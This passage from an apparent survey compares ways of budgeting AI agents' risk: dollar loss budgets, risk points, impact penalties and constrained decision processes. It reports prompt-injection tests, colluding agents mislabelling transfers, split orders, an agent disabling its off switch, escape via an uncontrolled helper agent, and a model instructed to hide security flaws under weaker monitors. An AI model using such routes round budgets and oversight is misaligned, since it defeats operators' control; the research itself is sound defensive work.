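Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the design by simulating the fifty purchasing agents mentioned earlier, each responsible for one product line. A run has 1,000 time steps. Normally an agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step, but a price alert raises this to 5% for 50 steps. At these rates, the agents together propose on average about 24 orders in normal times and 125 during the alert. The median order is worth about $15,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of residual loss. Under local checks,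 the software limits each order to $50,000 and restricts how often each agent can order. Under the budget, it also keeps the running total of charges below $250,000.

Local checks approved every order, and losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. Under the budget, losses stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs, which puts the true failure rate below 1.3% with 95% confidence. Losses under the budget averaged about $120,000, or 0.48 times the tolerance. This ratio is the average loss of 25% divided by the charge of 52%. A company that sets its budget equal to its tolerance therefore leaves about half of that tolerance unused in a typical run because of the safety margin.

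Local checks were safe with ten agents. With 200 agents, losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance, and with 1,000 they reached 48 times, while losses under the budget stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance throughout. The multiple reaches 48 because the tolerance stays at $250,000 while the fleet becomes 20 times larger (20 × 2.4 = 48). An operator could tighten every agent's cap as the fleet grew, but the tighter caps would also block orders on days without an alert.

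Two other tests show why the software has to keep a total and reserve in advance:

- An attacker tried to move $1.5 million in many small orders. Local checks let all of it through, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces were. At 52% that comes to $239,000 in charges, so the attacker still used up almost the whole budget and left little for honest agents. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount to $200,000.
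- A circuit breaker, which stops all orders once observed losses reach the tolerance, let losses reach 1.03 times the tolerance when it saw them immediately. With a delay of 50 steps they reached 2.2 times, because the orders had already gone out.

A budget that counts each order's residual loss also allowed more work than a face-value cap, which counts every order at its full price whether or not the company can get the money back. On a mix of refundable and final orders, agents under the residual-loss budget carried out 1.8 times as much business by value. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types of order became more alike, so it depends on differences among the orders.

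All routine orders went through before the alert, but only 14% did during it, and afterwards even routine orders had to wait for the budget to renew. Allowing a manager to approve up to 50 exceptions per period restored 93% of the later orders but added $75,000 in approved risk. Separate sub-budgets for workflows also helped. With a rogue workflow running, a compliant one completed 89% of its work instead of 48%. A scalar budget therefore works better with some internal limits on who may spend it.

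### How the prices fail

All of these results assume correct prices. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also made the prices wrong in several ways, and the budget failed badly.

| Prices | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0% |
| Half the correct charge | 32% |
| Final transfers priced as refundable | 77% |
| Alert cuts average recovery from 75% to 25%, prices unchanged | 59% |
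| Same alert, software raises prices after five steps | 39% |

The 32% matters because half of the correct charge is 26% of an order's value, almost exactly the true average loss of 25%. If a budget charged only the expected loss, with no margin, losses would therefore exceed the company's tolerance in about a third of runs. Doubling the budget has the same effect as halving every charge, and it led to losses above the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. An operator who charges average losses needs to set the limit well below what the company can afford to lose.

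It makes sense to err on the high side when setting charges, because charges that are too high cause a more visible problem. At four times the correct charge, agents carried out only 5% of the business they proposed. Managers would notice this quickly and could lower the charges, whereas charges that are too low show no sign of trouble until the losses arrive.

In the worst case, colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable ones, and $1.0 million got through because the charges were low. The registry is meant to prevent this, so the test shows how much its protection depends on the people who maintain it.

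The price alert causes a subtler failure, in which the ledger undercounts losses. If every agent buys at once and the company then recovers only 25% of each order on average, the average loss is 75% of an order's value, but the ledger still records 52%, so every $100 charged to the budget represents about $144 of losses. Runs in which routine orders had already used part of the budget could still end within the tolerance. If routine orders and alert orders each used half the budget, the average loss would be about $240,000, just under the limit. Raising prices during the alert helped only if the software detected the problem almost at once. With a delay of ten steps, the result was no better than if the software had never detected it.

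Real agents do seem to act together in this way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public sets of agent tests. The outside action an agent took, such as a payment or a deletion, depended far more on its task than on which agent it was. When many agents with different tasks read the same planted instruction, 84% of them on average took the same outside action. The simulation also assumes that recovery falls when agents act together, which these runs don't show.

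The software therefore guarantees only that the recorded charges stay within the limit. Whether the actual losses also stay within it depends on how well the charges estimate them. Chen proves a similar result that holds at a chosen confidence level, provided each charge is at least as large as the true one. Estimates that are accurate only on average don't meet this condition. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the estimate was too low for 54% of the actions that ran without a check, and the harm from those actions exceeded the budget by 10% at one setting and 2% at another.

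### Losses that resist a price

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler write that "data exposure, availability damage, and reputational harm resist a common scalar". Their simulation doesn't test this, because its agents only buy things and every loss is already in dollars. The 1.8-fold gain comes from pricing different kinds of purchase, so it isn't evidence that a company can count a leaked customer file or a narrowed goal against the same budget.

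Chen runs into the same difficulty. *Insuring Every Action* puts commitments to outsiders, such as emails and bookings, in a separate class, because the agent can't cancel someone else's claim and such a reversal "cannot be priced at any budget". Yet the software does assign them a value in budget units. In a test on recorded airline conversations, flight bookings in this class fit within the budget when it rose from 500 to 750 units. A scalar budget needs a value for every action it covers, so an action without a defensible value will get an arbitrary one unless the operator removes it from the budget.

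Charging the correct expected loss for an action also doesn't prevent it if the budget is large enough. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs in which agents cleaned up or repaired a database. With budgets of up to 6,250 units, the software never let an agent carry out a destructive action, such as deleting a whole table. At 6,500 units, agents did so in 53.3% of runs, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. Without any budget, the average loss was between $988 and $1,226, depending on the model. Increasing the budget by 4% removed most of the protection because the larger budget was just enough to cover one destructive action.

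Supporters of a scalar budget can reply that this is what a price is for. If the company would accept $20,000 of risk to finish a valuable job, it should let the agent take that risk. This argument is persuasive if whoever set the limit had the deletion in mind, but less so if the limit was meant to cover hundreds of small expenses and happened to be large enough for one disaster.

### Scores that don't stand for money

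A budget can also use points that don't stand for any amount of loss. Pan and colleagues, whose shared budget for agents appeared earlier, calculate their points in two ways. First, a set of rules assigns each action to one of four risk levels, worth 0.5, 2, 6 and 12 points, based on certain words, personal data and outside recipients. The rules then multiply the points by a factor for the kind of operation (0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending something over a network and 2.2 for anything irreversible), by a further 1.8 if the action reaches an outside recipient, and by up to 2.5 for personal data. They can also add up to 2 points for words such as "payment" in the tool's name.

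Second, a language model, GPT-5 mini, reads a description of the action and rates its risk from 0 to 1. The software combines this rating with the points from the rules into one cost. Pan and colleagues give no formula for combining them, so a reader can't work out how many points a given rating is worth.

In the migration, the rules alone would give a tool called "delete backup" 6 × 2.2 = 13.2 points. The name "send email" contains two of the listed danger words, so a message to a customer starts at 12 points and reaches at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9. The welcome message in the approved plan would therefore score almost three times as high as destroying the backup. The model's rating might correct this, but there is no basis in the points for deciding which action should score higher. With expected loss, the operator could at least check what welcome messages have cost the company.

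To check the budget before each action, the software generates 200 possible outcomes, scores them and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. If this average is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. If it equals the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and the work then stops. If it is higher, the software rejects the action and asks the agent for another, and after repeated failures (three, for example) it ends the task with a safe standard reply. Averaging only the worst outcomes is meant to catch actions that are usually harmless but occasionally cause large losses, which an average over all 200 could hide.

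Pan and colleagues tested the method mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. Averaged over four language models, the success rate fell from 76.89% to 45.15% for attacks through the user's request and from 48.60% to 29.73% for attacks through material the agent reads while working. Performance on tasks without an attack rose slightly, from 61.81% to 63.63%. The method needed 2.34 times as much computing as an undefended agent. On a separate set of tests with GPT-4o, it missed 3.93% of risky cases and flagged 36.68% of harmless ones.

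The budget accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, attacks through the user's request succeeded 81.25% of the time against GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, up from 48.40%. But this variant had no limit at all, so the result doesn't show that a running total is better than a cap on each action. In another variant, the software ignored how risk carries over from earlier actions, and the success rate rose only to 53.75%.

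Pan and colleagues tried seven limits from 5 to 10,000 points and chose 20 because it gave a good balance between safety and useful work. This method is reasonable, and it doesn't require a record of past losses, which many operators lack. However, the limit reflects the tests they used. A hospital and a toy shop could tolerate very different losses, and neither could tell from the number 20 whether the limit suited them. The $250,000 limit for the purchasing agents at least starts from a loss the company said it could bear, although Mohammadi and Bindschaedler warn that such a tolerance doesn't translate directly into a budget for charges.

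The irreversibility budget for military agents in Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap* has the same weakness, since its scores from 0 to 1 have no outside unit. It does share two strengths of a scalar budget. Agents must show their commander their planned actions and how much of the budget these would use, and a group of agents has a joint limit. In a hypothetical mission, eight surveillance drones may each use 5 points but only 25 in total, so many small commitments can't add up unnoticed. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider simple addition suitable when irreversible actions are rare and people supervise them closely, but not for large fleets whose losses are linked.

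Sahoo adds up scores only for irreversibility. The remaining irreversibility budget is one of six measures of how well the commander controls the drones; another is whether they respond to corrections. *The Controllability Trap* combines the six by taking the lowest. At one point in the imagined mission, the drones have 71% of their irreversibility budget left, but false sensor data has lowered the measure of how closely their beliefs match the commander's to 0.58. The drones may then take only reversible actions. Averaging the six measures would have given 0.78, which would have led only to closer monitoring.

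## One budget in units of impact

Expected loss needs a price for every effect, and points need someone to judge how bad each effect is. Some AI safety researchers have looked for a common unit that needs neither. An *impact measure* is a formula that scores how much an agent changes its surroundings relative to a baseline. The best-developed ones score how much an action changes what the agent could still achieve. A broken vase and a wiped disk are very different, but both rule out some futures. If researchers could count those futures, they wouldn't need a list of harmful effects or a table of prices.

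Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The designer subtracts a penalty for impact:

score = reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

A *state* is a complete description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, *d* is the impact measure, and β is a weight that sets how much reward offsets one unit of impact. The baseline is usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, so planned work also uses some of the budget.

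### Unreachable states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent could get from one state to another. They define the *reachability* of state *y* from state *x* as

R(x; y) = the highest average of γᴺ that any strategy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, time stops mattering and R is the probability of ever getting there. The simplest impact measure is then

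unreachability = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

If γ is below 1, this score reflects how many steps it would take to undo an effect, and an irreversible effect scores 1, the maximum. Measured from the start of a job, breaking a hundred vases therefore scores the same as breaking one, and any damage after the first irreversible act adds nothing to the score.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a small grid in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It can later push the box back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it return to the exact starting state. Both pushes therefore score 1, and with this penalty the agent took the shortest route under every baseline the researchers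 tried.

### Counting the lost states

*Relative reachability* restores the degrees. It looks at every possible state *s*, not only the baseline, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

relative reachability = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases that cannot be mended. There are four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable at the start. Once the agent breaks the first vase, only the two states in which that vase is broken remain reachable.

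| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 of 4 | 1 | 3/4 |

In the box test, pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is elsewhere, so it gets a higher penalty than pushing the box to the right. With this penalty, the agent took the safe route.

The degrees are unevenly spaced, though, because each broken vase halves the number of reachable states. Breaking *k* vases therefore scores 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, so the first vase adds 0.5 to the total and the tenth adds less than 0.001. In a budget, breaking something precious would use only half as much if the agent had already broken something worthless.

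In the database migration, the same arithmetic can give the strange result that deleting the old backup scores the same as sending the welcome message. Suppose a state's description records only whether the backup exists and whether the message has gone out. Nobody can recover the backup or unsend the message, so each action halves the reachable states and scores 0.5. To give the deletion a higher score, the designer would have to include the backup's purpose, for example by also recording whether staff have restored lost records, which they can do only while the backup exists. The choice of what to include in a state therefore partly determines how actions score relative to each other, as prices did.

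### Goals instead of states

In 2018 Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, proposed counting goals instead of states. In *attainable utility preservation*, the designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't have to pursue. For each goal, the software estimates the *attainable utility*, the score the agent could reach if it pursued that goal as well as possible from then on. The penalty is the average change:

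penalty = average over the goals of |attainable utility after doing nothing − attainable utility after the action|

The original version averages over every goal that a computer could evaluate, with more weight on simpler goals. Practical versions use a short list.

TurnTrout's example is small enough to compute by hand. An agent on a grid must paint the square to its right, which it can do by knocking over a bucket. It can also walk into a closet through a one-way door. Each of four auxiliary goals is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not.

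| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square is painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The square is unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent is in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent is outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that acquires power is dangerous even if it has broken nothing. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that someone is about to switch it off. Once it is off it can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch raises every attainable utility from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, and the penalty is 0.95. If the formula counted only losses, the penalty would be 0. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a grid test that measured impact against a world where the agent did nothing. Agents penalized only for lost reachability or lost attainable utility disabled the switch,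 while agents penalized for change in either direction left it alone.

If a budget counts gains as well as losses, improvements also use it up. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that such a budget would discourage an agent from capturing carbon dioxide as a free by-product of its work.

### A budget counted in paperclips

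A penalty of 1/4 means little on its own, so TurnTrout proposed a physical standard for it. Engineers build a device that, on a signal from the agent, uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for sending that signal is one unit of impact, and the designer gives the agent a budget of *N* units:

adjusted utility = utility − (sum of the penalties) / (*N* × penalty for one paperclip)

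Utility lies between 0 and 1, so a plan that uses more than *N* units has a negative score. The agent never chooses such a plan, because doing nothing scores at least 0. In the painting example, TurnTrout sets *N* to 1 and the unit to 1/2. Painting uses half the budget and scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Entering the closet uses the whole budget, achieves nothing and scores −1. Disabling the off switch would use 1.9 times the budget.

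This budget is a single number on a ratio scale, because doing nothing has a measured impact of zero and every other plan's impact is a multiple of the paperclip's. The designer starts with a very small *N* and raises it until the agent does something useful. The weakness, as TurnTrout admits, is that nobody knows which new plans one more unit allows until they try it, and people who want better results will be tempted to keep raising *N*.

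An agent could enlarge its own budget by making paperclips more disruptive to produce. To prevent this, TurnTrout's design adds a penalty of 1.01, more than any utility could offset, to any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. The software also sets the unit to the smallest non-zero value it has ever measured, so the budget can shrink over time but can't grow.

TurnTrout also found that the agent has to keep track of the penalties it has already incurred. For example, an agent might expect a button to yield 0.5 utility at a penalty of 0.1 per press. It would never plan more than five presses. But if the button keeps failing and the agent makes a new plan each time, it can keep pressing forever, because each new plan leaves out the earlier penalties. Subtracting all past penalties from every plan except doing nothing fixes this.

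#### No refunds

The total is a sum of absolute values, so no later action can reduce it. TurnTrout regards this as a strength, and one of the tests by Krakovna and colleagues shows why. In the test, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent lifts it off, which earns it a reward. The intact vase is a deviation from a baseline in which the agent did nothing, and under most penalties with that baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. TurnTrout's rule compares each action with doing nothing at that moment (the *stepwise inaction* baseline), and under this rule the agent left the vase off the belt.

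The same rule gives no credit for repairs. In an example that Lindner and colleagues retell, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The software charges for the vase when the agent opens the door and gives nothing back when the agent closes it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget for purchasing agents instead releases the charge when an order is cancelled or refunded. Their rule is better for ordinary work, where operators want agents to clean up after themselves. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should be free to undo the means to its task, such as opening a door, but not the results, such as rescuing a vase. They knew of no baseline that achieves both.

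#### Step size and epochs

Like the action-by-action count of changed facts in automated planning, the total depends on what counts as one action. If an agent's attainable utility for some goal falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then recovers to 0.7, the change is 0.1 if the software counts one action and 0.5 if it counts two. Unlike Chen's charge for cumulative payments, the total can rise when the agent divides its work into smaller actions, though it can never fall. This error is on the safe side, but an operator who switches to software that logs smaller steps would have to set *N* again. TurnTrout later tentatively reported a new version of the penalty for long-term effects that seems to give the same total however the work is divided.

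The running total resets to zero at the end of each *epoch*, a period much longer than the agent's plans, such as 100 years. The agent therefore has *N* units per epoch and can gain by delaying an effect until the next epoch. The formula also captures less of an action's long-term impact near the end of an epoch. TurnTrout lists both as open problems. One proposed defence would add the prohibitive penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its own goal, on the theory that tricks to avoid the impact penalty include at least one such action.

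### A penalty or a hard limit

A designer can use an impact score in two ways. Let *R* be the allowance, such as the impact of *N* paperclips. Under a penalty, the agent picks the plan with the highest value of utility − impact/*R*. Under a hard limit, it picks the plan with the highest utility among those with an impact of at most *R*. Suppose a migration agent can do nothing or choose one of three plans, with invented scores:

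| Plan | Utility | Impact | Chosen under a limit once *R* reaches | Chosen under a penalty once *R* passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful migration | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Fast migration | 0.7 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Taking over the data centre | 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

Under the penalty, the agent accepts more impact only when the added utility outweighs the added penalty. The fast migration adds only 0.1 to utility and 3 to impact, so it isn't worth choosing until *R* passes 3/0.1 = 30. A designer who raises *R* step by step has a wide margin, because the takeover becomes attractive at 45 times the allowance that first permits the careful migration. Under the limit, the margin is 25 times.

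Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a strict rule because it is more flexible. A rule against making the starting state unreachable would stop an agent from breaking a vase to cross a room faster, but it would also stop the agent from breaking the eggs it needs for an omelette. With a suitable weight, a penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

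If utility has no upper bound, a plan with a high enough payoff can outweigh the penalty of its impact divided by *R*, however large that impact is. Such a plan is likely to be the kind that people most want to prevent. TurnTrout's design avoids this by keeping utility between 0 and 1. No plan can gain more than 1, so no plan with an impact above *R* is worth choosing. The penalty therefore rules out every plan that a hard limit of *R* would, and it also discourages impact below *R*.

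However, the penalty can fail where the limit works. Suppose the measure wrongly gives the takeover an impact of 3 instead of 50. Under a penalty, the agent does nothing until *R* reaches 3 and then takes over the data centre. No value of *R* makes the careful migration the best choice. Under a limit between 2 and 3, the agent would choose the careful migration. Lindner and colleagues describe this danger in general terms, citing a 2017 paper in which Armstrong and Levinstein found that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. A designer who starts with a heavy penalty and reduces it in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

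### How exchange rates come back

An impact score was meant to spare people from deciding how many skipped checks equal one lost backup. The original experiments cast doubt on this. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on small grids for 10,000 attempts each. For each combination of grid and penalty, they tried eight values of β, the penalty's weight, from 0.1 to 300. They kept the value that performed best on a second score, hidden from the agent, that represented what the designer really wanted. The weight was therefore chosen by people who already knew which outcome was right, and an operator with a new task has no second score to choose it with. TurnTrout, who ran similar tests, relayed a critic's remark that they were like demonstrating a system's intelligence by having it play tic-tac-toe.

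The choice of baseline also changed the results. In another test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because an eaten dish is an irreversible change. They left it alone when the baseline was inaction. But inaction isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car has no impact compared with the baseline.

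Neither baseline gives sensible charges for all four deviations in the migration. The $80 overspend reduces the agent's ability to do anything that needs money, and the deletion makes some states unreachable, so both get a charge. Moving only the active customers changes the world less than moving everyone, so narrowing the goal saves budget when the baseline is inaction. It also gets almost no charge when the baseline is the approved plan, because someone can move the other customers later. The skipped check gets no charge under either baseline unless the software also predicts what the check would have found.

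Lindner and colleagues argue that a measure of the size of an impact can't replace a judgement of its value. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It will choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction gives off only oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because a heavy penalty shuts the plant down and a light one lets the toxic waste out. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats a more extreme case, in which an AI system notices that its actions will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass.

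Attainable utility avoids measuring mass, but its list of goals determines how much each change counts, as prices would. If one of four auxiliary goals needs the old backup, deleting it scores 1/4. If the designer adds six more goals and two of them need the backup, the same deletion scores 3/10. A commenter on TurnTrout's post objected in 2018 that the method depends crucially on a good set of goals. TurnTrout replied that the content of the goals hardly matters for a capable agent. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, so even a random list would be enough to detect a grab for power. He later narrowed the idea to penalising an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, which requires no knowledge of human values.

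That reply is plausible for catastrophes, which were his main concern. It doesn't help an operator who wants to compare a deleted backup with a welcome message, since neither gives the agent much power and a random list of goals would rank them at random. The reply is also incomplete for catastrophes. TurnTrout expected that building a powerful second agent would be penalized about as much as becoming one, but Naiff and Goel report a later argument that an agent can escape a penalty on gaining power by creating a helper it doesn't control, because the formula counts only what the agent itself could achieve.

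Another commenter doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do something useful. A constant penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet nearly all of TurnTrout's criteria, but the agent would never act. Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value some states much more than others and suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Such weights would fix the problem of the backup and the message, but they would also be exchange rates.

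### Adjusting the weight as the agent works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but give up its neutrality. Several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each action that the agent proposes. They also score a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person. The penalty is

Δ = Σ |overseer's score for the action − same overseer's score for the fallback|

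and the agent takes the action with the highest value of utility − λΔ. The overseers don't need to agree on what is good. An action is expensive if many of them rate it very differently from the fallback.

The weight λ is no longer fixed. After each action someone reports a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1, and the software updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the average loss the operator will accept and η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, which is exactly a rate of 5%.

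Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight so heavy that the agent always chooses the fallback. If λ* is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the second term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.4 after 3,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has arranged. It does require that the fallback is always harmless, that every other action gets at least some penalty, and that someone observes the loss after each action. Delayed reports add a term that shrinks with time, but reports with a consistent bias can shift the average permanently.

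The researchers tested the method on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort. About half the time, the researchers secretly instructed the model to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed every patch, each copy seeing four random files from the project. The fallback was the lowest-effort patch, which never contained a planted flaw.

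| Rule | Patches chosen with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws stayed close to the target or below it. In another test, the flaw rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target when the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, while a rival majority-vote method overshot the target substantially. In a text adventure game with labels for unethical acts, agents with targets of 5%, 10% and 15% had violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an agent without a penalty. With the 15% target, the agent earned as much reward as the unpenalised one.

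At the 5% target, the agent solved 43 software issues instead of 36, a small gain, and 15 of the patches it chose had a planted security flaw. Few companies would accept that many flaws for seven more working patches. The guarantee can hold even with poor overseers, because a heavier weight makes the agent choose the fallback more often, but this leaves more issues unsolved.

The method replaces the hard choice of a weight on impact with two choices an operator may find easier: what counts as a loss and how often to tolerate it. It doesn't justify the exchange rates among the overseers. It adds their scores, so an overseer who uses the whole scale affects the total more than one who stays near the middle.

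It also controls a rate rather than a fixed total, so a 5% target allows 50 fully harmful actions in 1,000 and 500 in 10,000. Overman and Bayati say that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions separately for those. The weight rises only after a loss, and no loss can count for more than 1. If λ were low when the migration agent proposed to delete the only backup, the deletion could go through, and at this step size the weight would then rise by at most 0.3.

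## Separate budgets for each kind of deviation

Separate budgets keep each limit in its own unit, so they don't need the exchange rates that prices, danger points and impact scores require. For the database migration, the limits are $120 of extra spending, no skipped checks, one deleted backup and 50,000 customers left for later.

### The case for keeping the limits apart

A single limit on total points lets an agent deviate more in one way if it deviates less in another. With a limit of 20 points and no other deviations, the migration agent could skip six checks or delete two backups. Under separate limits, staying within the spending plan doesn't allow it to skip more checks.

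Separate limits also mean that people need to decide only about things they know. A finance manager can say how much extra spending is tolerable, and a database engineer can say which checks matter.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar case about training neural networks. Developers often turn a requirement into a penalty with a fixed weight, as designers do with impact measures. They write that the weight "has no meaning on its own" because it only sets how much one quantity counts against others in different units. With a limit, the developer specifies the result they want. A limit is also harder to relax unnoticed, because raising it visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

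Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest weights violated the requirement, and the six largest overshot it. They then set the limit directly and let the software adjust the weight during training, much as Overman and Bayati do. This worked for 15 of 20 settings of the adjustment speed. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but results can be very sensitive to the weight. In a simulated robot task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), agents trained with a weight of 1 went far over the limit, and those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any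 reward.

These experiments compare limits with penalties that have no limit, so they are only indirect evidence against a scalar budget, which has one. The point about accountability applies to both penalties and scalar budgets. An operator who cuts the charge for a skipped check from $120 to $60 lets an agent skip about twice as many checks, even though the official limit is still $800.

### Constrained decision processes

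The standard mathematical model of separate budgets is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats at book length. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward for each action. The constrained version adds a cost for every kind of deviation, with a limit on each:

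maximise the expected total reward, subject to E[C(d)] ≤ B(d) for every kind *d*

where E[C(d)] is the expected total cost of kind *d* and B(d) is its limit.

Suppose the operator has 100 databases to move and three methods, with invented figures:

| Method | Customers moved on time | Extra spending | Checks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60,000 | $0 | 0 |
| Extra computing | 90,000 | $200 | 0 |
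| Skip a check | 80,000 | $0 | 1 |

The operator allows $12,000 of extra spending and loosens the limit on skipped checks to 20 over the whole job. The best plan uses extra computing on 60 databases, skips a check on 20 and uses the standard method on the other 20. It moves 8.2 million customers on time and reaches both limits.

The two limits imply an exchange rate, although nobody has set one. Another $200 would let the agent upgrade one more database from the standard method to extra computing, which adds 30,000 customers, or 150 per dollar. One more skipped check would add 20,000 customers. At the margin, a skipped check is worth as much to the job as 20,000/150 ≈ $133 of spending. The figures 150 and 20,000 are the *Lagrange multipliers* of the two limits, meaning the extra reward from relaxing each limit by one unit. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*,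 describes multipliers as conversion factors that merge several rewards into one.

The operator can compare this implied rate of $133 per skipped check with the earlier estimate of harm, an expected loss of $120 per skipped check. On that estimate the limits are slightly out of balance, because the company is spending $133 to avoid a $120 loss. It could allow one more skipped check, cut spending by $133 and move just as many customers. If the true figure is $240, the company is accepting a $240 loss to save $133, and the operator should allow fewer skipped checks and more spending. Separate limits therefore only delay the need to set prices, because the operator still needs them to check whether the limits are in balance.

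The implied rate also depends on the other limits. If the operator raises the spending limit to $18,000, the best plan uses extra computing on 90 databases and skips a check on only 10. Half the allowance for skipped checks is then unused, so raising that allowance would add nothing and its multiplier falls to zero, even though faulty exports are as harmful as before. The multiplier measures how much a limit holds back the work, so an operator can't use it to measure harm.

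### Why the multipliers can't replace the limits

Szepesvári shows why the operator can't replace the limits with penalties of 150 customers per dollar and 20,000 per skipped check. Under those penalties, all three methods score the same: 60,000 for the standard one, 90,000 − 200 × 150 = 60,000 for extra computing, and 80,000 − 20,000 = 60,000 for skipping a check. Without the limits, which keep the number of skipped checks at 20, an agent guided only by the penalties could skip a check on all 100 databases.

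With a single database, the agent can't divide the work among methods, so to meet the same limits on average it has to choose at random, skipping a check with 20% probability. Szepesvári notes that such randomness is hard to justify to the people affected and makes decisions harder to explain. Without randomness, the best available result can be much worse, and no known method can quickly determine in every case whether any plan meets all the limits.

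The random plan also shows a weakness of limits on expected totals. An average of 0.2 skipped checks means one run in five skips a check. An operator who wants every run to comply needs a hard cap on each run. Most software for AI agents uses this kind of cap.

### Agents with several limits

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They propose four separate limits for such an agent:

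*B* = (tool calls, tokens, time, risk)

The agent's total tool use, token use and time each have a separate limit that the agent must stay below. Before the agent changes anything on the network, the software must estimate the probability that the change would break a policy or a safety condition, and this probability must be no higher than a threshold ε. If the agent exceeds its tool, token or time limit, it stops and hands the case to a person with a record of every tool call and its result. If the estimated probability is above ε, the software rejects the change, suggests safer alternatives and refers the case to a person.

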